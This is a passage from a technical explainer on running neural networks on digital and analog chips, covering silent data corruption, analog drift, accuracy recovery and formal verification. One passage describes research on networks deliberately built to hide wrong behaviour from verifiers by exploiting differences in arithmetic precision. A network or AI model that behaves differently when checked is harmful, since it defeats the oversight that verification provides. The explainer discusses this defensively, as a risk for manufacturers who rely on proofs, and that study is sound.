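Repeatability may slow a bedside monitor or a car's camera little or not at all, because a small INT8 model is often the efficient choice anyway. The slowdown is greater for a large language model on a shared server, although it is much smaller in the latest figures than in those from 2025. In both cases, engineers have to choose repeatability deliberately and check that they have achieved it.

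### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

All these methods assume that the chip does its arithmetic correctly. Some chips occasionally produce a wrong number without crashing or reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. Meta, which runs very large numbers of AI chips, estimates the rate at about one fault per thousand devices (Meta, 2025). Cosmic rays, which can flip a stored bit, historically caused about one fault per million devices, according to a summary of Meta's work by the software company ZenML.

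These figures are faults per device with no time period, so they can't be compared directly with a safety target such as failures per billion hours. They also come from densely packed chips in data centres. A simpler chip in a medical device may have a very different fault rate, and an aircraft at cruising altitude receives more cosmic radiation than a server on the ground.

In large systems, the faults are frequent enough to matter. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that operators of large AI training runs can expect a fault every week or two. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta also had to deal with silent corruption when it introduced a new type of AMD GPU. After its engineers resolved this and other problems, training failures fell to less than half their peak rate.

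Silent corruption is a form of hardware variability, somewhat like analog errors. Meta found that it depends on a device's voltage, temperature and age, and that a chip may pass every check for months before it starts to fail. It can also depend on the exact numbers in a calculation, so no test can cover every case. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defective GPUs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and found that the usual test programs miss many of them and that engineers often can't tell a hardware fault from a software one.

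Silent corruption affects few chips, but a single error can be much larger than a typical analog one. In INT8, the monitor's heart-rate weight of 127 is stored as 01111111. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 126 and hardly affects the score, but flipping the first bit changes it to −1. The first patient's score then falls from 0.161 to about −0.24, and the alarm does not sound.

Error-correcting memory protects against many faults of this type. A common design stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 per cent more memory. In each group, it can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two flipped bits. But it protects only stored numbers. If the multiplier produces a wrong result, the memory will calculate check bits for the wrong number and store it as if it were correct.

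*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. A safety test that flips one bit at a time would therefore miss many realistic faults.

A manufacturer can guard against arithmetic errors by running each calculation on two chips and comparing the results. If the software is repeatable, any difference means there is a fault. Comparing two analog chips would require a tolerance for differences, which could hide small faults. But the second digital chip roughly doubles the energy used for the calculation, which matters in an implant or a drone.

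## How large analog errors are and what form they take

A day after someone writes a network into analog memory, a typical weight is off by about 3 per cent of the largest weight in its array. In simulations, errors of this size can make a large network useless, although engineers can recover most of its average accuracy. They know much less about which of the network's decisions still change and how poorly the worst chips perform. The measurements come mainly from single cells and small arrays, while most results for large networks are simulated.

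### Writing and reading a cell

Much of the research uses two types of memory cell. A phase-change cell stores a weight in a material that conducts well where it is crystalline and poorly where it is glassy. A resistive-memory cell stores the weight in a thin oxide film whose conductance depends on how its defects are arranged.

*All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of an array of 32 resistive cells with conductances from 10 to 90 µS. The equipment set each cell by applying short pulses and checking the conductance after each one until it was close enough to the target. Getting within 2 per cent took about 11 pulses on average, and getting within 0.2 per cent took about 89. With the 0.2 per cent tolerance, typical errors were less than 0.1 µS at first, but ten minutes later they had grown to about 0.6 µS.

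Writing the cells carefully therefore loses much of its benefit quickly. In simulations by Karfakis and Gupta, the finer setting added about 0.7 bits of precision after one second but only 0.2 bits after a day. Each reading also adds fresh noise, which was 0.2 to 2 per cent of the conductance in earlier measurements on similar cells.

### How conductances drift

The conductance of a phase-change cell follows a power law:

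G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where t is the time since writing, t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν is the drift coefficient. Each tenfold increase in age removes the same percentage, so a cell loses as much between its first and tenth day as between its first and tenth second.

*Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (Syed, Coccia and colleagues, 2026) reports a median drift coefficient of 0.006, measured in 64 cells of a new IBM design, and drift up to 20 times lower than in a conventional cell.

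For resistive memory, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA+*, a paper on correcting drift digitally, use a statistical model. The average shift and the spread around it, both in microsiemens, are

mean = 0.089 × log(t) and spread = 0.042 × log(t) + 0.4118,

with t in seconds. They do not state the base of the logarithm, which makes a large difference. After an hour, a natural logarithm gives a mean shift of 0.73 µS, while a base-10 logarithm gives 0.32 µS. Falcone's team, whose cells the model describes, measured about 0.7 µS, so the logarithm must be natural. They also found that conductance falls on average, although the formula in *VeRA+* adds the shift to the target.

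The table applies both laws. The second phase-change column uses a coefficient ten times as large as the first, to show how strongly the result depends on the coefficient.

| Age | Phase-change loss since 1 second, ν = 0.006 | Same, ν = 0.06 | Resistive mean shift | Resistive spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.8% | 39% | −0.73 µS | 0.76 µS |
| 1 day | 6.6% | 49% | −1.01 µS | 0.89 µS |
| 1 year | 9.8% | 65% | −1.54 µS | 1.14 µS |

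The one-year resistive figures are extrapolated from measurements that ended after a week. The shifts are small compared with the cells' 80 µS range, but they are about the same at every conductance, so a cell at 90 µS would lose 1.7 per cent of its conductance in a year and a cell at 10 µS would lose 15 per cent.

These constants also apply only to one type of cell. When Dong and colleagues made resistive cells with different materials and measured them after a week, the drift depended on the stored conductance.

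### Shared errors and separate errors

If every cell lost 49 per cent of its conductance, engineers could correct the error by doubling the outputs. Differences between cells are harder to correct. If one phase-change cell has a drift coefficient of 0.05 and another 0.07, the ratio of their conductances changes by about a quarter in a day. With coefficients of 0.005 and 0.007, it changes by only 2.3 per cent, so slower drift also tends to keep differences between cells small.

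Like drift, temperature changes affect all cells in largely the same way, and their effect can be larger. Activation energy determines how strongly conductance rises with temperature. In the cells that Syed and colleagues measured, it is about 0.10 electronvolts in the lowest-conductance state, so warming a cell in that state from 20 to 40°C would raise its conductance by about 29 per cent. The glassy material alone has an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts, and its conductance would double over the same range.

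In resistive memory, a reference cell can cancel the shared part of the drift. Karfakis and Gupta simulate arrays in which each weight is the difference in conductance between one cell and a reference cell that ages alongside it. The 80 µS range must cover both negative and positive weights, so the largest weight is a difference of 40 µS. After a day, the mean shift cancels, but the two spreads combine to √(0.89² + 0.89²) = 1.26 µS, or 3.1 per cent of the largest weight.

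Their simulation, which includes further sources of error, gives nearly the same result. They express it as an effective precision of 4.14 bits, using the formula

b = log₂(2w_max / (√12 × σ)),

where w_max is the largest weight and σ is the typical error. Solving for σ gives 3.3 per cent of w_max.

The bedside monitor's assumed error of 3 per cent was therefore realistic for a large weight, but a weight a tenth the size of the largest would typically be off by a third of its value. Some errors are also much larger than is typical. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 17 of the 262,144 weights in a 512 × 512 array will be off by more than 13 per cent of the largest weight.

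Phase-change memory has a similar average error after a day, about 3.0 per cent, once engineers correct for the shared loss, but the typical error at the worst conductance level is about 14 per cent.

### What these errors do to a large network

Karfakis and Gupta simulated how such errors affect existing networks not adapted to analog hardware. With resistive memory and 6-bit analog-to-digital converters, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5 to 37.4 per cent one day after its weights were written to the memory. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent on four sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

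The damage grows sharply with the size of the error. In another simulation of ViT-B/16, halving the noise brought the untreated classifier close to its accuracy under exact computation. Better cells could therefore greatly reduce the damage, and a study that assumes slightly less noisy cells can reach a much more favourable conclusion.

Accuracy also depends on the reference. With 8-bit converters and five days of ageing, the untreated classifier scored 24.8 per cent when the reference cells aged alongside the weights, but 0.1 per cent with a fixed reference. This effect may partly explain the steep decline in simulations by Dong and colleagues, where the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 per cent to 33.5 per cent after an hour and 0.7 per cent after a day.

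Other networks degrade very little. In the same study, the language model BERT-base's score for judging whether two questions meant the same thing fell only from 90.1 to 88.8 per cent over ten simulated years. BERT-base is a transformer, a type of network common in language models, while ResNet-50 is convolutional, meaning that it slides small filters across an image. Transformers are not always more robust, however. *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which image-classifying transformers tolerated less noise than convolutional networks of similar size. Engineers therefore need to test each network on its own task.

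### Centring and rotation

Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining. ViT-B/16 returned to 82.9 per cent and Phi-4 to 72.2 per cent. Their method rearranges each layer's calculation so that it gives the same result in exact arithmetic but suffers less from analog errors:

Wx = Rₒᵀ (Rₒ W Rᵢᵀ) (Rᵢ(x − μ)) + Wμ.

Here μ is the average input, and Rₒ and Rᵢ are rotations, which mix numbers in a way that a later step can exactly undo. The array stores the middle part, Rₒ W Rᵢᵀ, and digital circuits compute the rest.

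The first step is centring. Digital circuits subtract the average input, μ, the array processes the difference, and digital circuits then add back the average's contribution, Wμ. Suppose the monitor's average patient has inputs of 0.4 and 0.7, which give an exact score of −0.08. The second patient's inputs of 0.5 and 0.6 differ from these by 0.1 and −0.1. Chip A, with its faulty weights of 0.485 and −0.412, computes 0.0897 for the difference, so the final score is 0.0097, close to the exact score of 0.010, and the alarm sounds. Without centring, chip A computed −0.005 and the alarm did not sound.

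Centring reduces the average error but can increase it for unusual patients. For a patient with inputs of 0.3 and 0.1, weight errors of 3 per cent can change the score by up to 0.006 without centring and 0.009 with it. This patient's score of 0.11 is high enough for the alarm to sound either way, but other patients' scores might be closer to the alarm threshold.

The second step is to rotate the outputs. Suppose four columns produce 8, 1, 0 and −1. A 6-bit converter shared by all four has to cover −8 to 8, so its steps are 0.25. The array can instead produce four mixtures, each half the sum of the four outputs after flipping the sign of a different one. The mixtures are −4, 3, 4 and 5, so the converter only has to cover −5 to 5, and its steps shrink to about 0.16. Applying the same mixing again restores 8, 1, 0 and −1.

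The third step is to rotate the inputs, which also mixes the weights. The largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, so one outlier increases the effect of a given conductance error on every weight. The two rotations together reduced the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight by a factor of 2.5 in ViT-B/16 and 2.9 in a small language model. When a layer spans several arrays, each array has its own input rotation, because mixing between arrays would add converter error.

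The type of rotation matters when all outputs share an error, such as one from an imperfect reference. Common rotations can concentrate that error in one output, making it 16 times as large in a block of 256. Karfakis and Gupta chose rotations that leave it evenly spread. With a fixed reference, ViT-B/16 scored 82.7 per cent with their rotations and 0.0 per cent with common ones.

The method adds less than 1 per cent to the number of operations. With 6-bit and 8-bit converters, every image classifier and the two largest language models came within 4.2 percentage points of their accuracy under exact computation. The gaps remained larger for smaller language models.

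Karfakis and Gupta simulated arrays ageing for five days without being rewritten after an initial calibration. The treated image classifiers lost at most 1.7 points, while the untreated ones collapsed. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost more than 1.7 points. Phase-change arrays also needed a fresh measurement of the shared loss at each reading. A medical device may be in service for ten years, much longer than the simulated period.

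### Training a network to tolerate errors

Hardware-aware training exposes a network to analog errors while it learns. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, applied it to two small language models. At each training step, they calculated the model's output with noisy weights:

W_noisy = W + γ × max|W| × τ,

where max|W| is the largest weight feeding an output, τ is a random number with a typical size of 1, and γ is 0.02 to 0.03. They then used the resulting mistakes to adjust the clean weights, so the model gradually found weights that worked despite the noise. They also repeatedly clipped large weights, which helped even more than the noise did, because smaller weights could then use more of the conductance range.

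The researchers did not have the original training data, so they had each model generate 20 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and trained the new version to match the original's predictions. For Phi-3-mini, the larger of the two models, this took 96 graphics processors about 230 hours. One round of training can serve many chips because it uses random noise rather than a copy of any one chip's errors. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) presents an approach that takes less computation and avoids retraining the full model.

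Büchel's team tested the models in simulation, with errors in writing the weights modelled on a real 64-core phase-change chip. These errors lowered the untreated Phi-3-mini's average score on nine sets of questions from 70.0 to 62.0 per cent, while the trained version scored 66.2 per cent. Preparing a model for low-precision digital hardware does not necessarily protect it from analog noise. After one popular method of 4-bit quantisation, Phi-3-mini scored 63.3 per cent without analog noise and 28.7 per cent with it.

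Karfakis and Gupta compared their method with this training, after increasing their simulated noise by 10 per cent to match. On four of the question sets, Phi-3-mini averaged 72.9 per cent untreated, 78.4 per cent with centring and rotation, and 79.7 per cent with training. Training therefore has a small advantage where it is practical.

All the results in the table come from simulations, which used different noise models. The figures after ± show how much accuracy typically varied between simulated chips.

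| Network and task | Exact | Analog, untreated | Analog, treated | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% | Centring and rotation |
| Phi-4, multiple-choice questions | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | Centring and rotation |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 76.1% | 61.3 ± 3.1% | 73.7 ± 0.1% | Centring and rotation |
| Phi-3-mini, school mathematics | 79.9% | 58.5 ± 8.1% | 71.4 ± 1.0% | Training |
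| Phi-3-mini, medical exam questions | 52.9% | 44.9 ± 2.4% | 46.4 ± 0.7% | Training |

The treatments help some tasks much more than others. Training recovered more than half of the loss in mathematics but less than a fifth of the loss on medical questions. According to Büchel and colleagues, researchers had confirmed the benefits of hardware-aware training on real chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights, while Phi-3-mini has more than 3 billion.

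### More precise analog arithmetic

Another approach is to combine several imprecise analog results into a precise one. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to solve Ax = b for x, with results measured on real chips.

A small analog circuit first finds a rough solution to the equation Ax = b. Other arrays multiply this solution by A very precisely, and the system subtracts the result from b. The first circuit then solves the equation again with the remainder in place of b, the system adds this correction to the solution, and the cycle repeats. In one experiment, each rough solution was off by 18.6 per cent on average. If every cycle leaves 18.6 per cent of the previous error, three cycles leave 0.6 per cent and nine leave less than one part in a million. In the largest test, with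 a 16 × 16 matrix, the relative error after ten cycles was around one part in 10 million.

This works because the system can check a solution by putting it back into the equation. A neural network's diagnosis cannot be checked this way, so the method does not directly apply to running a network.

An analog system can multiply precisely and repeatably if, like a digital chip, it leaves a gap between levels that is wider than the noise. Zuo and colleagues split each number in the matrix A into 3-bit digits and stored each digit in its own cell, using only eight widely spaced conductance levels. In one experiment, all 1,152 partial results were exactly right. This method requires more cells and more conversions. That experiment needed 288 low-precision multiplications for a matrix with only 16 entries.

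A residue number system is another way to get precise results from coarse converters. It represents a number by its remainders after division by several small numbers. With divisors 7, 8 and 9, the number 100 becomes 2, 4 and 1, and no other whole number from 0 to 503 has the same three remainders. A converter then has to distinguish at most nine levels instead of 504.

But a small analog error can cause a very large numerical error. If noise changes the last remainder from 1 to 2, the three remainders represent 380 instead of 100. An additional remainder can reveal many such errors but requires more hardware. Without one, the method replaces frequent small errors with rare large ones, which can be worse for safety even if average accuracy improves.

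### Steering a spacecraft

Every error in the output of a network that controls a machine changes the command, whereas an image classifier still gives the right answer despite small errors if the correct label scores highest. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (Rudge, Izzo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small control network that chooses the direction of a spacecraft's thrust.

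The network's loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between its control angles and the best ones, so a perfect match scores 0. Even after hardware-aware training, the best analog version had about ten times the loss of the digital one. With one memory device per slice and one slice per weight, the loss was about 0.14. Spreading each weight over eight slices halved it to 0.07. If the loss describes the angle between two thrust directions, 0.07 corresponds to an error of roughly 22 degrees, and a tenth of that loss to roughly 7 degrees.

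After 48 hours of drift, the loss had doubled with phase-change memory and grown by half with resistive memory. When 10 per cent of the devices were stuck at their lowest conductance, the loss rose to about 0.34, and with more stuck devices it reached the level of an untrained network. Retraining with 10 per cent stuck reduced the loss to about 0.086, but a spacecraft would need either the power and data to retrain in flight or a link to Earth.

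Rudge and colleagues consider the effects of drift and faults negligible or easy to correct, and attribute most of the gap to noise. But drift doubles the loss in two days, so this understates its effect unless the spacecraft regularly rewrites its weights. The team trained both versions for only half as long as usual, so longer training might improve the results.

A real controller measures the spacecraft's position repeatedly, so later commands can correct some earlier errors. But the noisy commands made the spacecraft's motion difficult to simulate, so the results do not show whether it would reach its target.

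### What average accuracy hides

The main results for classifiers and language models are averages over whole test sets, which show little about individual decisions. Suppose ViT-B/16 classifies 10,000 photographs and its accuracy falls from 84.5 to 82.9 per cent. At least 160 answers must have changed from right to wrong, but as many as 1,710 could have if 1,550 others changed from wrong to right. Finding the actual number would require comparing the answers one by one. In the ARM study, such a comparison showed that INT8 changed 27 labels out of 1,000.

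Averages over chips can similarly hide bad ones. On the school mathematics test, the accuracy of the untreated Phi-3-mini typically varied by 8.1 points between simulated chips, so a buyer could have received a chip much worse than average. Training reduced this variation to 1.0 point. But Büchel and colleagues simulated only ten chips for each result. Even if all ten meet a requirement, up to 26 per cent of chips could still fail it, at 95 per cent confidence. Simulated chips also follow the assumed noise model, so they can't reveal a faulty production batch.

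Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. When Büchel's team tested Phi-3-mini, analog noise reduced how often it refused harmful requests from 82.0 to 73.3 per cent, and how often it wrongly refused harmless ones from 18.4 to 11.4 per cent. The researchers summarized the results as the difference between the two rates, which hardly changed, from 63.6 to 61.9 points, although the model answered substantially more harmful requests. With hardware-aware training, noise barely affected how often the model refused harmful requests.

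With noise, the other untreated model, Llama-3.2-1B, refused slightly more harmful requests on average, though the results varied widely between chips. Analog errors could also make a bedside monitor either more or less likely to raise an alarm. If heat or drift lowered all its scores, it would give fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies, and its overall accuracy might stay the same.

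## What a proof about a neural network covers once it runs on a chip

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has a certain property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. For a critical device, such a proof can be much stronger evidence than high average accuracy. But most proofs describe an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a digital chip rounds its results and an analog chip also stores its weights inexactly.

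Engineers can extend a proof to a digital chip in several ways, at least for small networks. In principle, they can also extend it to an analog chip, but an analog chip's errors can be more than a thousand times as large as a digital chip's and may use up the whole safety margin.

### A proof for two neurons

Most verification research concerns robustness, which means that a network gives the same label to all inputs close to a given one. If x is the original input and ε is the permitted distance, the property is

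label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Suppose the bedside monitor has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, between its inputs and its score:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5x₁)
- score = h₁ − h₂

Here x₁ is the heart rate and x₂ the blood oxygen, and the alarm threshold is still zero. The first patient's inputs, 0.8 and 0.6, give h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.2 and a score of 0.30. An engineer wants to prove that the alarm will still sound if each reading is off by up to 0.05.

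The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number with a range and works out the lowest and highest possible result at every step. The heart rate is between 0.75 and 0.85, and the oxygen is between 0.55 and 0.65. The lowest possible h₁ is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.425, and the highest possible h₂ is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.275. The score therefore cannot fall below 0.425 − 0.275 = 0.15, and the alarm sounds for every input in the range. The same calculation proves that the alarm sounds for any ε below 0.10.

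A verifier, a program that produces such proofs, is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it can also prove every true property. Interval bounds are sound but not complete, because they ignore that both neurons receive the same readings. If the score were h₁ + h₂, they would give a range of 0.55 to 0.85, although the true range is 0.65 to 0.75. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs, or split the input range into smaller pieces and bound each separately.

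Researchers hold a neural network verification competition every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks ranging from 275 weights to 138 million, although the verifiers did not solve every problem. One set of problems, from aviation, contains 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. Researchers originally needed between seconds and days to verify each property, and some runs never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed just under two minutes.

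### The proved network and the running one

A property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on a chip. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply between layers. SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|, so its result should never fall when x rises. But in FP32, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. A proof that a monitor's score never falls as the heart rate rises could therefore be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for the network running on the chip.

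An attacker can also use rounding to hide harmful behaviour from a verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One recognised 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the eight well-known verifiers they tried on these networks missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four types of test, because it had checked the ideal network and not all the ways a computer might run it.

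A network is very unlikely to contain such a trap by accident, so the finding matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from someone else and relies on a proof instead of inspecting how it was made.

Szász and colleagues also proved that interval bounds are sound for the running network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the chip. If the order can change from run to run, the verifier has to find the order that gives the worst result, and the researchers suspect that no efficient method can do this in general. Repeatable hardware therefore makes a network easier to verify as well as to test.

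Rounding also causes disagreements when nobody is trying to deceive a verifier. A verifier can refute a property by finding a counterexample, an input that breaks it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples in the competition broke a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the main part of the competition twice, first requiring a counterexample to break the property exactly, then allowing it to fall short by up to a millionth.

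The looser rule accepts more counterexamples, so it counts more proofs as wrong. Excluding one tool that relies on sampling, the number of results marked as wrong or unsupported rose from 7 to 58, out of more than 11,000. These results are a small share of the total, but they are the close cases where a safety proof would be most useful.

For the 2026 competition, the organisers specified which software would check the counterexamples. They also stopped counting a proof as wrong if the counterexample worked only within a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these changes make the competition reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for every possible implementation.

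### Leaving a margin for rounding

One way to extend a proof to a real chip is to require a slightly larger safety margin. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a fast type of proof based on a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how steeply the network's output can change. If the winning class leads the others by m, it will still lead for every input within distance ε, provided that

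m > L × ε.

For the two-neuron monitor, L is about 2.12 when distance between inputs is measured in a straight line. The first patient's score is 0.30, so the monitor is guaranteed to raise an alarm for every input within 0.30/2.12, or about 0.14, of that patient's input.

Murray first checked whether rounding can break such guarantees in practice. On three ordinary image classifiers running in FP32, a search found failures only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances researchers normally use, 0.14 to 0.3, a search around the test images found none.

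Murray altered a digit classifier's weights to amplify its rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, meaning that the network would classify any image within a set distance of them the same way. But for 24 of these, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently.

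The corrected test is

m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ limits the effect of rounding at the original input and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. These limits hold whatever order the chip adds the numbers in. They do not cover chips that depart from the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, as some specialised AI hardware does.

The margin only slightly reduced the share of certified images for most of the networks that Murray tested. On handwritten digits, the share fell from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent. It rose to 32.95 per cent when Murray used measurements from a 64-bit run to tighten the limits. The size of the network does not explain the drop, because a network of the same design lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten letters and digits.

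The smallest of these networks had 216,000 weights. One of the larger ones had five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4.2 million weights. After some preparation for each network, certifying an input took a few milliseconds on a laptop, so even a small company could check a whole test set.

### Verifying the program itself

Engineers can also verify the code that runs the network, including its actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs for which they already knew the right answer. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights.

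On average, the verifiers gave the right answer in 11 per cent of cases, the wrong answer in 3 per cent and no definite answer in the rest. The 3 per cent figure makes the verifiers look too reliable, because 225 of their 1,018 definite answers, or about 22 per cent, were wrong. Most of these errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not make a device less safe. But in ten cases a verifier declared an unsafe program safe.

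The verifiers did much better on parts of networks than on whole ones. They correctly solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers. Of 296 problems about small control networks, one verifier solved 80 and the other seven solved none. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC made no mistakes in the main test. Its 2024 version solved 162 problems, its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes.

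For now, this method can help to check a single function or layer, but it can rarely verify a complete network of useful size.

### Whole-number networks

An INT8 network avoids much of the problem because its sums come out the same in any order. If a proof also accounts for the rounding between layers and the size of each accumulator, it applies to every chip that follows the same rules.

The two-neuron monitor can run entirely in whole numbers if its designers multiply the inputs by 100 and the weights of h₁ and h₂ by 2. The first patient's readings become 80 and 60, so h₁ is 2 × 80 − 60 = 100, h₂ is 2 × 60 − 80 = 40, and the score is 60. If each reading can be off by up to 5 units, there are only 11 × 11 = 121 possible inputs, and a computer can run the monitor on all of them. The lowest score is 30, or 0.15 on the original scale, and no rounding error can change it.

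Trying every input quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A 784-pixel image with 11 possible values per pixel has 11^784 versions, so the verifier has to use bounds instead, though it can still calculate them exactly. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled whole numbers, as a promising route to sound proofs.

There is less evidence about large integer networks. The closest examples in the 2026 competition are three traffic-sign classifiers with 905,000 to 1.7 million weights, in which each neuron outputs only the sign of its total. They also contain scaling steps that are not done entirely in whole numbers.

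| Method | What the proof covers | Network size |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic | The ideal network | Competition problems with up to 138 million weights, not all solved |
| Rounding margin, Murray | Standard floating-point arithmetic in a known format | 216,000 to about 4.2 million weights |
| Software verifiers, Manino and colleagues | The program's own arithmetic | Up to 170,000 weights, but few whole networks solved |
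| Whole-number verification | Every chip that follows the same integer rules | Related competition problems with up to 1.7 million weights |

### Analog weights as ranges

For an analog chip, an engineer can give each weight a range that is wide enough to contain the chip's errors, and then bound the output over every combination of inputs and weights. Suppose every weight in the two-neuron monitor can be off by 5 per cent, including the two weights of 1 and −1 that combine h₁ and h₂ into the score. If each reading can still be off by 0.05, the bounds are:

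- h₁ ≥ 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.525 × 0.65 = 0.371
- h₂ ≤ 1.05 × 0.65 − 0.475 × 0.75 = 0.326
- score ≥ 0.95 × 0.371 − 1.05 × 0.326 = 0.010

The alarm still sounds on every chip within the tolerance, but the guaranteed score has fallen from 0.15 to 0.010. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the weight errors grow.

| Largest weight error | Lowest score if readings are off by up to 0.05 | Largest reading error the proof can cover |
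|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| 3% | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| 5% | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 10% | −0.130 | 0.007 |

These bounds are not overcautious for this small network. If readings can be off by 0.06, a chip with 5 per cent weight errors can fail to sound the alarm for inputs of 0.74 and 0.66, even though the exact model scores them at 0.12.

The table also makes analog hardware look more accurate than it is, because small weights in a real array do not have proportionally small errors. If every weight in the monitor can be off by 0.05, a weight of 0.5 can be off by 10 per cent. With reading errors of up to 0.05 as well, the lowest possible score is −0.025, and the proof no longer holds.

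Worst-case bounds are even weaker for larger networks. If a signal passes through ten weights in a row and each is off by 5 per cent, its final size can be anywhere from 60 to 163 per cent of the correct value.

Murray's work allows a rough comparison with digital rounding. It treats rounding as a small change to each weight, of at most

(1 + u)^n − 1

times the weight's size, where n is the number of inputs to the layer and u is the largest relative error of one rounding step. For FP32 and 512 inputs, the limit is about 0.003 per cent. For a 16-bit format, it is already about 6 per cent with 128 inputs, and Murray's method certified nothing in that format. It would probably do little better for an analog chip with 5 per cent errors, at least without tighter bounds.

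### Probabilities instead of limits

Independent errors tend to cancel, but worst-case bounds don't account for this. An engineer can instead treat each weight as a random variable and calculate how often a chip would fail.

Suppose the monitor's weight errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are typically 5 per cent. At the least favourable readings within 0.05 of the first patient's, the exact score is 0.15 and the typical error in the score is about 0.061. Roughly 7 chips in 1,000 would fail to raise the alarm for at least some readings in that range. If the typical weight error were 3 per cent, about 1 chip in 50,000 would fail in this way.

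This approach gives a much more useful result for a large network, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If many weights share an error, failures could be far more common than calculated. A proof based on ranges holds however the errors are related, as long as each error stays within its range. But errors that follow a bell curve have no upper limit, so a manufacturer would need to make the ranges very wide or reject chips with unusually large errors.

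Testing a random sample of chips does not fully solve this problem, because a targeted search for harmful combinations of errors can find larger failures. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports this for a simulated network that computes with waves. Such failures may never occur in production if they require a thousand independent errors to line up, but they might be common if a single hot component can cause them.

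### Research on proofs with uncertain weights

Most verification research varies the inputs and keeps the weights fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) argues that certification authorities also care about failures that change the weights. Analog variation is one cause, but flipped bits and quantisation also change the weights of digital networks. Better methods for verifying networks under weight changes would therefore help both types of hardware.

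*NNV3* (2026) describes a verifier with a component called ModelStar, which accepts a range for each weight in fully connected layers and two-dimensional image filters. If only one layer has uncertain weights and the input is fixed, ModelStar calculates that layer's possible outputs exactly. If several layers have uncertain weights, it produces bounds that are sound but may be loose. Nearly every layer on an analog chip has uncertain weights, so the looser bounds apply there.

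*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes another approach, from 2020, which calculates how far a network's weights can move before its prediction might change. For the first patient and reading errors of up to 0.05, every weight in the two-neuron monitor can be off by up to about 5.3 per cent without changing the prediction. A manufacturer could use this figure as a limit on weight errors in its chips, although other patients would need tighter limits.

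Exact answers are likely to remain difficult for large networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that, for networks that replace negative numbers with zero, as the monitor does, the hardest cases are not so contrived that a little random noise in the weights would remove them.

Training can make a network more tolerant of weight errors, but it does not prove that the network will tolerate them. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) derives a mathematical limit on how well noisy networks generalise and tests training methods in simulations of analog hardware. Its results apply to performance across many inputs and do not guarantee any particular decision. No published proof appears to cover a complete, manufactured analog chip with all its sources of error.

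### One proof for each chip

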